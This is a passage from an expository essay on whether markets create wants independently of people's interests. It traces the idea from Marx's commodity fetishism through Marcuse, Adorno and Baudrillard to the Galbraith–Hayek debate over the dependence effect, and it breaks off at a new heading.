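# The fetishization of needs: whether markets shape wants independently of people's real interests

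## What does it mean to say that needs have been fetishized?

To fetishize needs is to treat them as given facts with their own authority, when they are products of a social process. Critics of market economies have used this idea, under several names, to argue that an economy can create the wants it then satisfies, and keep doing so with little regard for what is good for people. Defenders of markets answer that most wants come from society in some way, and that buyers are usually better judges of their own lives than critics are. The dispute began in Marxist theory, spread to economics, psychology and moral philosophy, and has recently extended to recommendation feeds and chatbots.

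A smartphone is a good thing to try the idea on. In January 2026 the British consumer group Which? surveyed 1,104 members of its panel who had replaced a phone, tablet or laptop in the previous five years. Some 58% of the smartphones still worked when their owners replaced them, Roberts-Thornton reports in *Not got the latest phone?* (2026). It would be easy to put this down to advertising and a taste for novelty, but Roberts-Thornton gives a duller explanation for much of it. Makers seal their phones to keep them slim and water-resistant, which turns a battery change into a delicate job. Spare parts and clear manuals are scarce. And people who bank, shop and talk to their families through a phone doubt that a repairer will be quick, while a new phone can arrive tomorrow. ("Working order" presumably also covers a good many phones with tired batteries.)

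The want for the new phone came partly from the maker's design choices, partly from the banks and shops that moved their business onto phones, and partly, perhaps, from an advert or a friend's better camera. It certainly serves the maker and the retailer. It probably serves the buyer too, given how hard the old phone is to repair, although a cheap battery swap might have served the buyer better. The shop's accounts would show the same sale whether or not the new phone was the better choice for the buyer.

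### Want, need, interest and preference

A want is something a person desires, whether or not having it would be good for them. A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm or to live well by some standard, though philosophers dispute the standard. A person's interests are what is in fact good for them. A preference is a ranking of options. Economists build on preferences largely because a person's choice gives some evidence of how they rank the options, but doesn't show whether the option they chose is good for them.

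Everyday talk does not sharply distinguish wants, needs, interests and preferences, and in easy cases they coincide. A thirsty person wants water, needs it, benefits from it and prefers it to most other things. In other cases they differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of small children, who often do not want the food they need. A patient may prefer a root canal to losing the tooth but want neither. A smoker can intensely want a cigarette while preferring a life without cigarettes.

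Needs and interests are harder to separate, because needs sound like a person's most important interests. The philosopher James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who must choose between exercise equipment and an extension to their library, and who prefer the extension. The equipment has the stronger claim to be called a need because it protects their health, while the extension is only something they want, though they understand what they are choosing. Griffin thought it odd to suppose that anyone had a duty to give them the equipment instead. If he is right, it can be in a person's interest to get something they want rather than something they need.

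Addiction is a more harmful case of needs diverging from interests. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that an addict can need a drug in the morally serious sense, because the addict cannot get rid of the desire and suffers harm when it goes unmet. Yet the same person would have been better off never acquiring the habit. A seller who gets a customer hooked has therefore created a real need and damaged the customer's interests by creating it.

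What counts as a need depends on the standard used, and philosophers disagree deeply about that standard. Brian Barry held that every statement of need is shorthand for "needs this in order to do that", so a need matters morally only because of its purpose. David Wiggins replied that in the central cases the purpose, avoiding harm, is already part of the word's meaning, so to need food is to face harm without it. David Miller also counted falling below a minimally decent life in one's own society as harm, which makes literacy a need in a technologically advanced country. By Miller's standard, a working phone may well be a need where the bank branches have closed.

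The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that refrigeration, central heating and internet access all began as things people merely wanted and are now widely regarded as needs. Perhaps, then, a need is only a desire that society has come to expect people to satisfy. The usual reply is to distinguish a need from its satisfiers, the particular goods that meet it in a particular place. People have always needed to keep food safe and to reach one another, and the fridge and the phone are recent ways of doing so. This reply works well for fridges, but less well for goods whose main use is to keep up with other people who own them.

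*Lacking, Needing, and Wanting* disputes the distinction between wants and needs, defending the view that to want something is to lack something one needs. This matches an older English use of "want" ("for want of a nail"), but it makes it awkward to describe people who want things that do them no good, and the argument that needs have been fetishized is about those people.

### From charms to commodities

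The word "fetish" comes from Europeans' descriptions of other people's religions. *Totems, Fetishes, and Enchanted Modernity*, an essay on Marx and idolatry, traces it to 1481, when Portuguese traders in West Africa called the cult objects of the Ashanti and Fanti peoples *feitiço*. That word comes from the Latin *facticius*, "made by art". A fetish in this sense is an object that people make and then credit with powers of its own.

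Some recent theorists regard the African fetish as largely a European projection. On this view, traders met people who would not part with certain objects even for substantial amounts of gold, and explained the refusal as superstition. If this is right, the term Marx later used to criticize market society was first used by traders from such a society to describe people who refused to sell.

Marx probably took the idea of fetishism from Charles de Brosses, the eighteenth-century French writer who made it into a general theory of early religion. In an 1842 newspaper article, Marx called fetishism "the religion of sensuous desire". In this early account, the worshipper imagines that a lifeless object will change its nature to grant a wish, but still has power over the object and smashes it when it stops working.

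Marx's *Capital Volume One* (1867) begins with the commodity, a useful thing made for exchange. A commodity has a use value, meaning its usefulness, and an exchange value, meaning the rate at which it trades for other things. Marx holds that the labour socially necessary to make a commodity determines its value, and that exchange value expresses that value. But producers work separately and come into contact only when they trade. A weaver sees 20 yards of linen trade for one coat, not the weaver's labour trade for a tailor's. The relation between two people's work therefore looks like a property of the linen and the coat, as weight is a property of iron.

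These ratios change without anyone deciding to change them, and people have to adapt. The producers' collective activity looks to them like something the goods are doing, and the goods, Marx writes, "rule the producers instead of being ruled by them". He finds the closest comparison in religion, where "the productions of the human brain appear as independent beings endowed with life". Marx uses the term commodity fetishism for treating relations between people as if they were properties of the goods they exchange.

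The fetishization of needs is an illusion that persists wherever the social relations behind it are hidden. It has little to do with greed or a passion for shopping, although people often use the phrase that way. Understanding the illusion does not dispel it. Marx compares the discovery that value comes from labour with the discovery of the gases that make up air, which left the atmosphere unchanged. A medieval serf who owed the lord days of labour was not under this illusion, because he could see whose labour it was and who got it.

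Most economists today reject the labour theory of value, and anyone who rejects it has to drop part of this account. They can still accept the rest, which is that millions of people jointly produce a pattern that none of them controls and that each encounters as an outside fact, as a tenant encounters the going rent.

### From goods to needs

Marx did not extend the charge of fetishism to needs. He says there is "nothing mysterious" about a commodity so far as it is useful, and that it makes no difference to the analysis whether the wants it satisfies come "from the stomach or from fancy". The vocabulary is also loose, since the standard English text has "human wants" where the translation of the first German edition, published as *The Commodity*, has "human needs". *Needs*, an essay that follows the philosopher Agnes Heller, points out that Marx never defines the term. Landa (2018), in *The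 Negation of Abnegation*, argues that Marx generally welcomed the growth of needs under capitalism and objected to the limits that profit set on what the masses could consume.

*The Limits to Satisfaction* credits the Hungarian philosopher György Lukács and the Frankfurt School, a circle of German critical theorists, with extending the analysis to culture and consumption, a step Marx had not taken. The two members of that circle most important to the study of needs are Theodor Adorno, who called need "a social category" in *Theses on Need* (1942), and Herbert Marcuse, who later wrote of "false needs".

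The French sociologist Jean Baudrillard extended the concept of fetishism most literally, in a 1972 essay published in English as *Beyond Use Value* (1981). Marx had treated usefulness as the straightforward side of the commodity, but Baudrillard argues that it is as much a social product as price. Before people can trade two things as equivalents, they must already regard both as items that satisfy needs, which puts a loaf and a concert ticket on one scale. A gift from a particular person is not on that scale, because nothing else could replace it. The same way of thinking redefines the owner as "a person with needs" to match the goods on offer. This is harder to see through than commodity fetishism because needs seem natural, while prices are at least recognizable as a human arrangement.

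Baudrillard's claim that needs are fetishized differs from the familiar complaint about artificial needs, which he dismisses as simplistic. He argues that the economy produces the very idea of a person as a bundle of needs, and that there is no natural set of needs to return to. The argument is clever but overreaches, since hunger existed before political economy. And if no need exists independently of the economic system, nobody can object that the system serves people's needs badly, as most critics of consumption want to do.

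A more modest version of the claim still holds, because people do take needs as given, forget how they arose, and let them justify whatever meets them. "Fetishization of needs" describes that habit rather than naming anyone's doctrine; Baudrillard's own phrase is "fetishism of use value". The habit has consequences because the word "need" carries authority. Len Doyal, in *Thinking about Human Need*, observes that self-proclaimed authorities have traditionally used the word to justify their power over others. A company that says it is "meeting a need" relies on the same authority. Doyal still treats needs as real, and he and Ian Gough have argued that everyone needs physical health and the mental competence to make choices.

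### Four claims in one

Leiss (1978), in *Needs, Exchanges and the Fetishism of Objects*, treated commodity fetishism and the contrast between true and false needs as separate lines of criticism, and found neither adequate for judging a modern consumer society. Part of the problem is that the complaint about needs combines at least four claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

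The *origin* claim is that markets produce many of the wants people have. This is almost trivially true of wants for particular goods, since nobody in 1900 wanted a smartphone, but it is much less certain of the underlying desires. Leiss describes Ponape, an island in Micronesia, where men competed for prestige at annual feasts with enormous yams, which they grew in secret and tended after dark. The desire to outdo the neighbours existed there without a consumer economy, and markets may mostly add more ways to pursue it.

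The *loop* claim is that satisfying wants produces more of them. The classic case comes from Thorstein Veblen, the American economist who coined "conspicuous consumption". If people want to be richer than those around them, each gain soon becomes the new normal, and no general rise in wealth can satisfy everybody. Where a want comes from is a separate question, because a want can come from the market and still stop when the buyer has the thing. Most households with a working fridge do not long for another. Phones may be becoming more like fridges in this respect. BGR's *People Are Keeping Their Smartphones For Longer (For A Good Reason)* cites a survey in which the average American kept a phone for about 29 months, up from 22 in 2016. This is weak evidence against a loop across the whole economy, since higher prices could explain some of the change and people may have spent the money on other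 gadgets.

*Independence* is the claim that people's interests do not steer the process. To make this precise, we can imagine that a product did its buyers no good and ask whether firms would still make it, and people would still want it, much as before. The more often the answer is yes, the more independent the process is. Markets respond to what people buy, so a defender of markets can say that interests steer production indirectly, through wants. The independence claim then depends on how well wants track interests, which will vary from one good to another.

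Wants can form a loop without being independent of a person's interests. Someone who learns to read comes to want books, and each book makes them want others. This can continue without end, but the reader's own good influences each step, because a reader who got nothing from the books would stop. Wants can also be independent of a person's interests even if the origin claim is false. The taste for sugar is inborn, but a food company can cater to it well past the point where it does the eater any good.

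The last claim, *worth*, is that satisfying such wants therefore matters less. The best-known argument for it is John Kenneth Galbraith's "dependence effect", his name for wants created by the process of satisfying them. Worth is a moral claim, and it does not follow even if independence is true. Suppose banking, work and family life moved onto the phone without anyone steering the change for the public's good, and would have done so even if it made everyone slightly worse off. A person whose phone breaks today still cannot pay the rent. Frankfurt's addict likewise has a need that arose from someone else's profit and hurts no less because of that. To get from independence to worth, a critic has to add the premise that a want's history affects how much it counts, even when going without would do the same harm.

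## How did Marx and later critics explain needs that serve the market?

Complaints that society manufactures needs are older than industry. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) that early people used their first spare time to make conveniences, grew used to them, and were then more unhappy to lose them than they had been happy to have them. Rousseau attributed this to habit, whereas G. W. F. Hegel also gave sellers a role. In the *Philosophy of Right* (1820), Hegel described a "system of needs" in which people earn a living by meeting one another's needs, and the needs multiply and grow more refined as they do so. He remarked that every comfort has some discomfort of its own, and that the need for something better comes less from the people who feel it than from those who hope to profit by it. He was not much alarmed by this, and Landa reads him as holding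 that the growth of needs was valuable in itself.

### Marx on how production makes its buyers

Marx attributed needs that serve the market to sellers' pursuit of profit. In *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, notebooks he wrote at 26 and never published, he claims that under private property "every person speculates on creating a new need in another". In his account, the seller looks for a customer's weakness, offers a pleasure that plays on it, and makes money once the customer depends on that pleasure. Marx compares the manufacturer to a eunuch flattering a jaded despot, and each product to bait.

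Marx's criticism applies to necessities as well as frivolous goods. He writes that "every real and possible need is a weakness", and one of his examples is the need for a roof. Landlords profited from their tenants' real need for shelter, and he notes that London's cellar dwellings earned more for the people who let them than the palaces did.

Marx also thought that the process that multiplies some people's needs takes away other people's. The rich acquire increasingly delicate appetites, while the worker in a cellar loses even the need for light and fresh air, in the sense that he no longer wants or expects them, though his health still requires them. The one need that the economic system produces in everybody is the need for money. Marx's symbol for this system is the English gin shop, which sells stupor to people whose lives have been made crude enough to want it.

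This vivid account relies heavily on the seller's cunning. It doesn't explain why the buyer comes to feel a new need, or why capitalism should create more new needs than a medieval fair. Marx offered answers to both questions in *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–8.

In the Grundrisse, Marx argues that production creates consumption in three ways. First, it supplies the thing to consume. Second, it determines how people consume it. "Hunger is hunger", but hunger satisfied by cooked meat eaten with a knife and fork differs from hunger satisfied by raw meat bolted down with the hands. Third, it creates the want, because people come to want a thing by encountering it, as works of art create a public that can enjoy art. Marx concludes, "Production thus creates the consumer." Consumption also affects production, since a railway that carries no trains is hardly a railway, and using things up gives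 people a reason to make more of them. Marx still treats production as the starting point of each cycle.

Marx presents this argument as one about production in general, not just capitalism. A village potter, for example, also teaches the village to want pots. So if markets create many of our wants, that isn't by itself an objection to them, since every other way of producing things creates wants too.

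Later in the notebooks, Marx describes a process peculiar to capitalism. If productivity doubles, a capital of 50 can do the work that used to take 100, leaving the other 50 and the workers it employed idle. To put them back to work, Marx argues, capitalists must open a new branch of production that "satisfies and brings forth a new need". They can also sell more of the old goods, or spread an existing taste to people who lack it. If the new branch then becomes more productive, it will free more capital, which will need a new use in turn. This process doesn't require producers to flatter their customers. An honest kettle maker would take part by finding a cheaper way to make kettles and a use for the savings.

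The argument has a gap, because if productivity doubled, people could work half as long and want nothing new. Marx thinks capitalism rules this out, since he holds that profit comes from labour and that capitalists therefore always seek more of it. Readers who reject that theory can still accept the weaker claim that a firm gains nothing when its customers decide they have enough.

### Did Marx object to new needs?

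Landa thinks Marx was nearly the opposite of the early enemy of consumerism that most readers have taken him for, and the texts give Landa a good deal of support. In the best passage, on thrift, Marx observes that each capitalist wants his own workers to save but everybody else's to spend, and so tries to "inspire them with new needs by constant chatter". In the next sentence, he calls this side of capitalism "an essential civilizing moment". Elsewhere in the same notebooks, he praises capital for breaking up old, complacent ways of living, and says that a person has to be highly cultured to enjoy many different things.

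Landa argues that even the 1844 notebooks have been quoted carelessly. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm cited Marx's remark that too many useful things produce too many useless people, and took it as a warning against production for its own sake. In context, Marx was mocking economists who wanted industry to stick to necessities. The "useless" people were those who would have no work if nobody bought luxuries. Fromm also emphasized Marx's contrast between being and having, and took "having" to mean buying things. But Marx used it to mean saving money. He complained that the less you eat, drink, buy books and go to the theatre or the pub, the more you save, and he preferred these pleasures to saving.

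On this reading, Marx objected to profit governing consumption and keeping most people's share of it small. A glut of shoes on the market means that the people who still want shoes can't pay for them, not that everyone has enough. Landa compares critics who scold ordinary shoppers to Jonas Hanway, the eighteenth-century Englishman who was appalled to see road menders drinking tea.

Landa is persuasive about the later Marx, but Marx's praise of capital was mixed, since he could welcome its results and still dislike what drove them. The passage that credits capital with a "great civilizing influence" also describes a system that exploits every natural and human quality, and in which nothing seems "higher in itself" than its use in production and exchange. Landa also concedes that the 1844 picture of consumption is unflattering, and that a better society would have no use for some of the goods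 this one makes. Marx seems to have believed that markets create wants, that they have to keep creating more, and that profit steers the process. He did not conclude that this makes the wants matter less, and in 1858 he came close to saying the reverse.

### Marcuse's false needs

By the 1960s many American workers had cars and televisions, and they showed little interest in revolution. Marx had not expected this. Kellner notes in *Critical Theory, Commodities and the Consumer Society* that Marx never believed consumption would make up for miserable work. Herbert Marcuse thought it had, and he tried to explain how with his theory of false needs.

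In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) grants that society has always shaped all human needs above the biological level, so a social origin can't be what makes a need false. He defines false needs by who benefits from implanting them and what satisfying them sustains. They are "superimposed upon the individual by particular social interests in his repression", and they perpetuate "toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice".

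Marcuse argues that a need can be false even if satisfying it is delightful and the person identifies with it completely. He calls the result "euphoria in unhappiness", and thinks that nobody has to protect such happiness if it stops people from seeing what is wrong with their society and how they might change it. Only the vital needs, which are food, clothing and housing at whatever standard the society could manage, have an unqualified claim to be met. He judges all other needs by whether meeting them serves the best development of everyone, given the resources available. He leaves the final judgment to individuals, but only once they are free enough to make it. He knows that this raises a problem about authority, which he has not solved.

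Marcuse argues that comfort keeps this system going. Goods bring habits and attitudes with them, so people who like their goods become attached to the society that supplies them. They "find their soul in their automobile". When a worker watches the same programme as the boss and holidays in the same resorts, class differences seem to have faded, although the boss still owns the factory. Marcuse calls this "a good way of life", better than the one before it, and argues that these improvements are an obstacle to anything different.

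Marcuse's neatest example comes from the defence industry rather than from shopping. In an account he quotes, defence companies employ people to think up new weapons and persuade the armed forces that their future depends on buying them. The companies rely on the military for orders, and the military learns from them which weapons it needs. Marcuse sees this "vicious circle" as the image of a whole society "driven by the growing needs which it generates". The case is easier to accept than the one about cars, perhaps because the seller's influence is open and the buyer is spending other people's money.

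Marcuse counts most of the prevailing needs "to relax, to have fun" as false. He means that they prop up a bad social order, which is different from being bad for the person who has them. A nurse who watches a television comedy after a twelve-hour shift benefits from it, because she laughs and sleeps better. Her need is still false under Marcuse's definition, because meeting it also helps to send her back to the ward in the morning without complaint.

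Marcuse would presumably answer that the nurse's larger interest lies in shorter shifts, and that the comedy weakens her desire for them. That may be true of some people, but he offers no evidence that rest reduces discontent, and an exhausted nurse may be less likely than a rested one to attend a union meeting. Even if a want helps to stabilize a society, the society may not have implanted it for that purpose, since people have told jokes and got drunk under every kind of government.

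Marcuse considers the objection that he overrates the media. He replies that the conditioning started long before radio and television, so people come to them already prepared. This makes the theory very difficult to test. If contented viewers are evidence of conditioning, and people who have never owned a television were just conditioned earlier, it isn't clear what would count as evidence against the theory.

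Kellner complains that Marcuse and his successors treat consumers as passive victims of a plan that always works. The rise of consumer society came with long and sometimes violent strikes, partly for higher wages to buy more things. An advertisement that makes a worker want a car may also make the worker want a pay rise, which the employer would resist. Marcuse could reply that strikers who want a car are asking for a larger share of the existing order. That seems a fair description of many strikes, though employers may still have found them destabilizing. *Needs* reports that Agnes Heller placed her hopes in "radical needs", such as the need for community, which capitalism creates but can't satisfy.

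### Adorno's case against sorting needs

Theodor Adorno had stopped dividing needs into genuine and false ones more than twenty years before Marcuse's book. New Left Review's *Introduction to ‘Theory of Needs’* describes the occasion, a meeting on 30 June 1942 at the Adornos' home in Los Angeles. Exiled members of the Frankfurt School attended, and the guests included Bertolt Brecht and the composer Hanns Eisler. The economist Friedrich Pollock asked whether a capitalism managed by the state could end economic crises and satisfy the masses. Marcuse was gripped by the thought that it might, and so take over socialism's job. Pollock wrote "Don't know" in answer to the question of how anyone could stop that.

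At that meeting, Adorno wanted to study how genuine and false needs had differed through history. Two months later, in his "Theses on Need", he argued against giving this distinction priority.

Adorno starts from an example similar to Marx's knife and fork. As a purely natural matter, he writes, people can satisfy hunger with locusts. But the hunger that people in his own society feel calls for food that does not disgust them, and that disgust has a whole history behind it. Nobody can separate the natural part of this hunger from the social part, and the same is true of every other need. A critic who appeals to nature against supposedly artificial wants is therefore only disguising an act of denial and domination.

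Adorno is also suspicious of ranking deep needs above shallow ones. In his view, the entertainment industry had by then taken over both, and a Beethoven symphony conducted by Toscanini was no better than the next entertainment film. He argues that the problem with so-called superficial needs is that the products sold to meet them don't satisfy them, not that the needs are superficial. People who spend the day as appendages of a machine want to escape it in the evening, but what they get is more of the same repetition.

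If the social and the natural are mixed in every need, no simple list can cleanly separate false needs from true ones. The people drawing up the list also grew up in the society they are criticizing. Somebody would have to apply the list too, and Adorno imagines official commissions that classify needs, decide that man does not live by bread alone, and replace part of an already inadequate bread ration with Gershwin records. He thinks people could stop worrying about whether their needs were legitimate if production went to what everyone most needs here and now.

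He proposes instead that society produce without restriction for the needs people actually have, including the ones capitalism gave them, and "especially these". Doing so would itself change the needs. Once people no longer lived under domination, they would find out which of their wants had depended on it, and those wants would disappear without anyone forbidding them.

Adorno uses the word "fetishistic" for the idea that the existing state of technology requires today's needs to continue. Because film studios and radio stations exist, it looks as though people must go on needing films and broadcasts. Adorno sees fear of unemployment behind this idea, since people would lose their jobs if production stopped. Capacity that people built to meet needs then becomes a reason for having those needs, and people mistake a human arrangement for a technical fact. The point also holds outside Marxism.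 Politicians use a version of this reasoning when they urge the public to spend more to save jobs in shops.

Adorno does not fully keep to his own rule. He calls the products of the culture industry "rubbish", and finds it absurd that a revolutionary society would want Hedy Lamarr's acting or Campbell's soup. In *The Concept of Need in the Thought of Theodor Adorno*, Nevasto (2019) asks how Adorno can blame capitalism for turning genuine needs into false ones if no one living under class domination can tell them apart. Nevasto thinks a careful reading can largely remove the inconsistency. One way is to treat the remark about Lamarr as a forecast of what people would drop, which could be wrong. People still want film stars after eight decades of growing prosperity, but this is only weak evidence against the forecast, because Adorno made the end of class rule a condition of it.

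### Baudrillard and the missing outside

Adorno thought the natural and social sides of a need cannot be separated. Jean Baudrillard went further, regarding even usefulness as a social product and denying that needs have a natural side for critics to appeal to.

In *The Consumer Society* (1970), Baudrillard argued that the economy produces a system of needs, made up of a general readiness to need things and a code by which a fridge, a sofa and a car jointly mark their owner's social position. Someone who refuses the car and buys a bicycle is still marking a position within that code. He rejected the idea that a company makes a product and then manufactures a need to match, since consumers often resist particular advertisements. He applied his argument even to survival, claiming that societies first decide what to set aside for the gods, the feast or the shareholders, and then call whatever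 remains "subsistence".

The point about particular products improves on theories that hold only if every advertisement works. The point about subsistence is too strong, because rulers and landlords have often decided how much food was left for everyone else, but not how much a body needs to stay alive.

If the system produces every need, critics have no obvious standpoint from which to judge it. Baudrillard looked for one in societies that live by gifts and ritual. He drew on the French writer Georges Bataille, who saw the essence of culture in spectacular destruction, such as the potlatches at which chiefs of the Pacific Northwest were said to burn their wealth. Graeber (2002), in *The Very Idea of Consumption*, points out that this almost never happened. The famous cases were three or four unusual potlatches around 1900, during a population collapse and an economic boom, while the ordinary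 ceremony was a fairly sedate distribution of blankets. Graeber suspects that Western readers loved the bonfires because they saw their own consumer society in them. If so, the gift economy is a poor standpoint for judging the market, because critics were partly reading their own market society into it.

Adorno's theses suggest a better basis for criticism. Without a theory of natural needs, a critic can compare what a product promises with what it delivers to the person who wanted it. Someone who turns to a screen to recover from work and gets up more tired can complain that they didn't get the rest they wanted. A critic can also point to suffering, such as hunger, which people recognize without a theory of human nature. Society partly shapes both standards, but criticism only requires that people can notice a disappointment that nobody meant to sell them. Baudrillard's theory cannot easily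 explain such disappointment, which seems a good reason to stop at Adorno's version.

### What people do with the things they buy

These theories mostly concern where wants come from, with little about what happens after the purchase. The British anthropologist Daniel Miller studied how people use what they buy. In a 1988 study, he described tenants on a London council estate who had all started with the same council kitchen and turned it into very different rooms. He argues that mass-produced goods are alien to people at first, and that people make them their own through use, often as part of looking after their families. Miller accepts that capitalism produced the goods but denies that this determines what they mean, and he thinks critics who describe the masses as manipulated have seldom asked them for their views. Landa mentions a later book in which Miller has an invented anthropologist,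 Grace, argue with a Green and a Marxist who both condemn consumption. Grace argues more successfully against the Green.

The sociologist Colin Campbell defended shoppers on a different ground, arguing that most of their pleasure lies in daydreaming about the product. He was answering the usual complaint that advertisements sell a fantasy, the product disappoints, and the buyer goes off to buy something else. If most of the pleasure is in the daydream, he argued, buyers are cheated less than critics suppose. Graeber, who reports this argument, thinks it has many problems and takes up one of them, the claim that this kind of pleasure is a modern invention. Medieval writers on love already thought that desire fed on images, and considered trying to seize the real thing a kind of illness.

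Graeber also questions the story of the creative consumer. Anthropologists kept announcing that their field had outgrown the Frankfurt School's gloomy view of consumption, although as far as he knew anthropology had never held that view. His main objection is to the word "consumption". It once meant waste or destruction, and it took on its modern sense in the late eighteenth century, when economists needed an opposite for "production". Scholars now apply it to nearly anything people do with bought goods outside paid work. Teenagers who form a band, write songs and rehearse in a garage count as consumers because they did not manufacture the guitars. A definition that wide is bound to include creative activity, so finding that consumption can be creative shows little, and calling the teenagers consumers credits industry with what they did.

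A sixteen-year-old who writes a love story about Kirk and Spock is certainly making her own meaning from television, but Graeber would call her writing a form of production. He thinks most viewing is nothing like this. People who work forty or fifty hours a week at dull or stressful jobs come home too drained for anything they would find more rewarding, and they watch television because it is the easiest thing to do. He concludes that an activity cannot be both creative and consumption.

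That division is a little too neat, because a family meal made from supermarket food is both, and Miller's kitchens probably are too. Graeber also gives no figures for how many viewers are exhausted and how many are enjoying the programme. But he is right that studies of shopping tend to leave out the working day, which brings the argument back to Marx's cellar tenant and Adorno's worker at the machine. Miller's example of the tenants answers the charge that buyers are dupes. But a family can love a kitchen it had no part in choosing, so the example doesn't settle Marx's question about what gets made and for whose profit.

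## Is a want worth less because production created it?

A common defence of markets is that they give people what they want. The American economist Frank Knight, who did much to make the theory of perfect competition precise, thought this defence incomplete. In *The Ethics of Competition*, Knight (1923) accepted that free competition tends to send resources wherever they add most to total output, measured in prices. But what people will pay for depends on what they want, and the economy they live in has largely formed their wants, along with their skills and opportunities. Knight concluded that anyone judging an economic system has to ask which wants it tends to encourage, as well as how well it meets existing wants.

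He makes a related point about machines. All the energy that goes into an engine comes out in some form, so nobody can call one engine more efficient than another without deciding which output is useful. This is easy with an electric motor, since people want the motion and have no use for the heat. An economy is harder to judge because people's wants supply the standard of usefulness, and the economy has helped to shape those wants. It could therefore do well by that standard partly because it influenced the standard.

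Knight did not conclude from this that new wants are bad. Knight (1922), in *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, quotes the economist J. M. Clark's remark that inside a single firm "one department furnishes the desires which the other departments are to satisfy". Writers such as Veblen had deplored this. Knight thought they would be right if a good life consisted in satisfying one's desires, because the best desires would then be small and easy to satisfy. But he thought most people chiefly want "more, and better wants". Someone who takes up the cello, for instance, may hope to come to love music they don't enjoy now. On this view, an economy that creates new wants is at fault only if those wants are bad.

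Knight expected purely cooperative or state-run economies to be less efficient, and he hoped that a clear view of competition's flaws would help people improve it. Bee and Lazega (2024), in *Frank Knight and the paradox of uncertainty*, think his 1923 essay was neither an attack on competition nor a defence of it, though scholars have read it both ways.

### Galbraith's squirrel

Thirty-five years later, Galbraith (1958) used the same observation more aggressively in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*. The book describes a country with plentiful private goods and shabby public services, and Galbraith wanted to know why so rich a country still treated higher production as a pressing task. He thought it was partly because economists assumed that wants do not become noticeably less urgent as people satisfy more of them, and that people have their wants independently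 of what firms produce.

He found the first assumption contrary to common sense but conceded that nobody could disprove it. Hunger seems worse than envy of a neighbour's new car, yet no one can put the two feelings side by side and measure them. He therefore attacked the second assumption, with an argument that has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The usual case for producing more in a rich country is that people urgently want the goods.
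2. This case works only if the wants arise independently of the production that satisfies them.
3. As a country grows richer, production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies.
4. Therefore, in a rich country, the urgency of people's wants cannot show that more production is urgent.

Galbraith defends the second premise with a story about a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or chamber pots. Anyone who found him the goods would be doing him a favour, however odd the goods were. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and each effort to satisfy them stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith compares someone who praises production for satisfying the wants it creates to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel itself is turning.

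Galbraith objects only to wants created by the process of satisfying them. He writes that wants can have "bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins" and that there can still be an admirable case for satisfying them. A man born with a longing for tail fins would have a perfectly good claim to a car that has them. By the same standard, even a taste for vegetables would be suspect if greengrocers had created it. Readers often mistake Galbraith for a critic of silly purchases, and David Henderson, in Econlib's biography of him, thinks many people liked *The Affluent Society* for that reason.

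In his account, production creates wants passively through emulation, as people come to want what their neighbours buy, and actively through advertising and salesmanship, whose central function he thinks is to create new wants. In a later edition he put total advertising spending in 1987 at about $110 billion, though he acknowledged that not all of it went on creating wants. These two processes need separate evidence and would call for different remedies, since banning advertising would not stop emulation.

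Galbraith also has a shorter argument, which is easy to confuse with the main one. A hungry man does not need advertising to make him want food, so if a firm has to persuade people to want something, they cannot want it very urgently. This argument concerns the strength of a want, and it applies only to the active route. It also assumes that a want that was weak before the campaign stays weak afterwards. This is doubtful, because few smokers urgently wanted nicotine before their first packet, but many did later.

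His conclusions also vary in strength. Early in the chapter he writes that a person's wants "cannot be urgent if they must be contrived for him". At the end he formally states a milder claim, that economists in a rich society can no longer assume that more production means more welfare, because welfare "may be the same". Most of his critics have attacked the stronger claim.

### Hayek's novels

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek, the best known of these critics, thought the whole book collapsed at this point. Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, makes two arguments, of which the first is the more famous:

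1. Beyond food, shelter and sex, people learn nearly all their wants from a society that already produces the things they come to want.
2. The want for literature is one of these, since nobody wanted novels before anyone had written one.
3. If a want were unimportant whenever production had created it, the want for literature would be unimportant.
4. But literature is important, so a want can matter even though production created it.

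Hayek therefore accepts most of Galbraith's factual premise but denies that anything follows from it about a want's importance. He says that his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. He asks whether anyone finds it reprehensible that schools try to give children a taste for poetry, and even employ writers to do it.

Knight would have agreed about the facts. In a 1931 paper he never published, he wrote that the satisfactions people get from consumption are "almost entirely cultural". Fiorito and Vatiero found the typescript among his papers (*Frank H. Knight on social values in economic consumption*). Knight was less cheerful than Hayek about the implications because he thought, like Veblen, that much of what people want from a higher income is to have more than others.

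Hayek does not think such rivalry is typical. Galbraith had quoted John Maynard Keynes, who divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and those that come from wanting to keep up or get ahead. Hayek objects that this division leaves out the great majority of goods, which people learn to want from others but enjoy for themselves. He adds that rivalry would not prove much even if it were typical. Europe used to have many genteel people who went short of food to keep up appearances, and nobody would infer that their incomes were larger than they could wisely use.

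His second argument is that the word "create" wrongly suggests that producers *determine* what people want. He concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if they did. But each producer competes with all the others, so its efforts are one influence among many, and the consumer still chooses between rival offers. Even people who heard from only one producer would see how others got on with the product, and he expects that example to influence them much more than the producer would.

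This is a fair correction to Galbraith's passive route. A man who sees his neighbour's new washing machine may envy the neighbour, but he may also have just learned that nobody needs to spend a day each week washing clothes by hand.

The economist Murray Rothbard argued that it is cheaper for a firm to find out what people already want than to create a new want. His example, in a part of *Man, Economy, and State* that also appears as the Mises Institute's *Professor Galbraith and the Sin of Affluence*, is a company selling a cleanser. The company could try to make people long for a blue cleanser, but it would be cheaper to discover that they dislike scrubbing and sell them one that needs no scrubbing. Rothbard also asks why firms spend heavily on market research if they can create any want they like. Henderson makes a similar point in Econlib about General Motors, one of Galbraith's favourite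 examples of a firm that could dictate taste. It had about half the American car market in 1967, but by 2005 its share had fallen by more than half.

These points count against the idea of an all-powerful producer, but much less against the idea that wants grow out of everyone's buying and selling together. Hayek accepts that such wants exist when he describes the "joint but uncoordinated efforts" of producers as one of the things that shape taste. How much advertising adds to this would have to be measured, and neither side had many figures.

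### A disciple's objections

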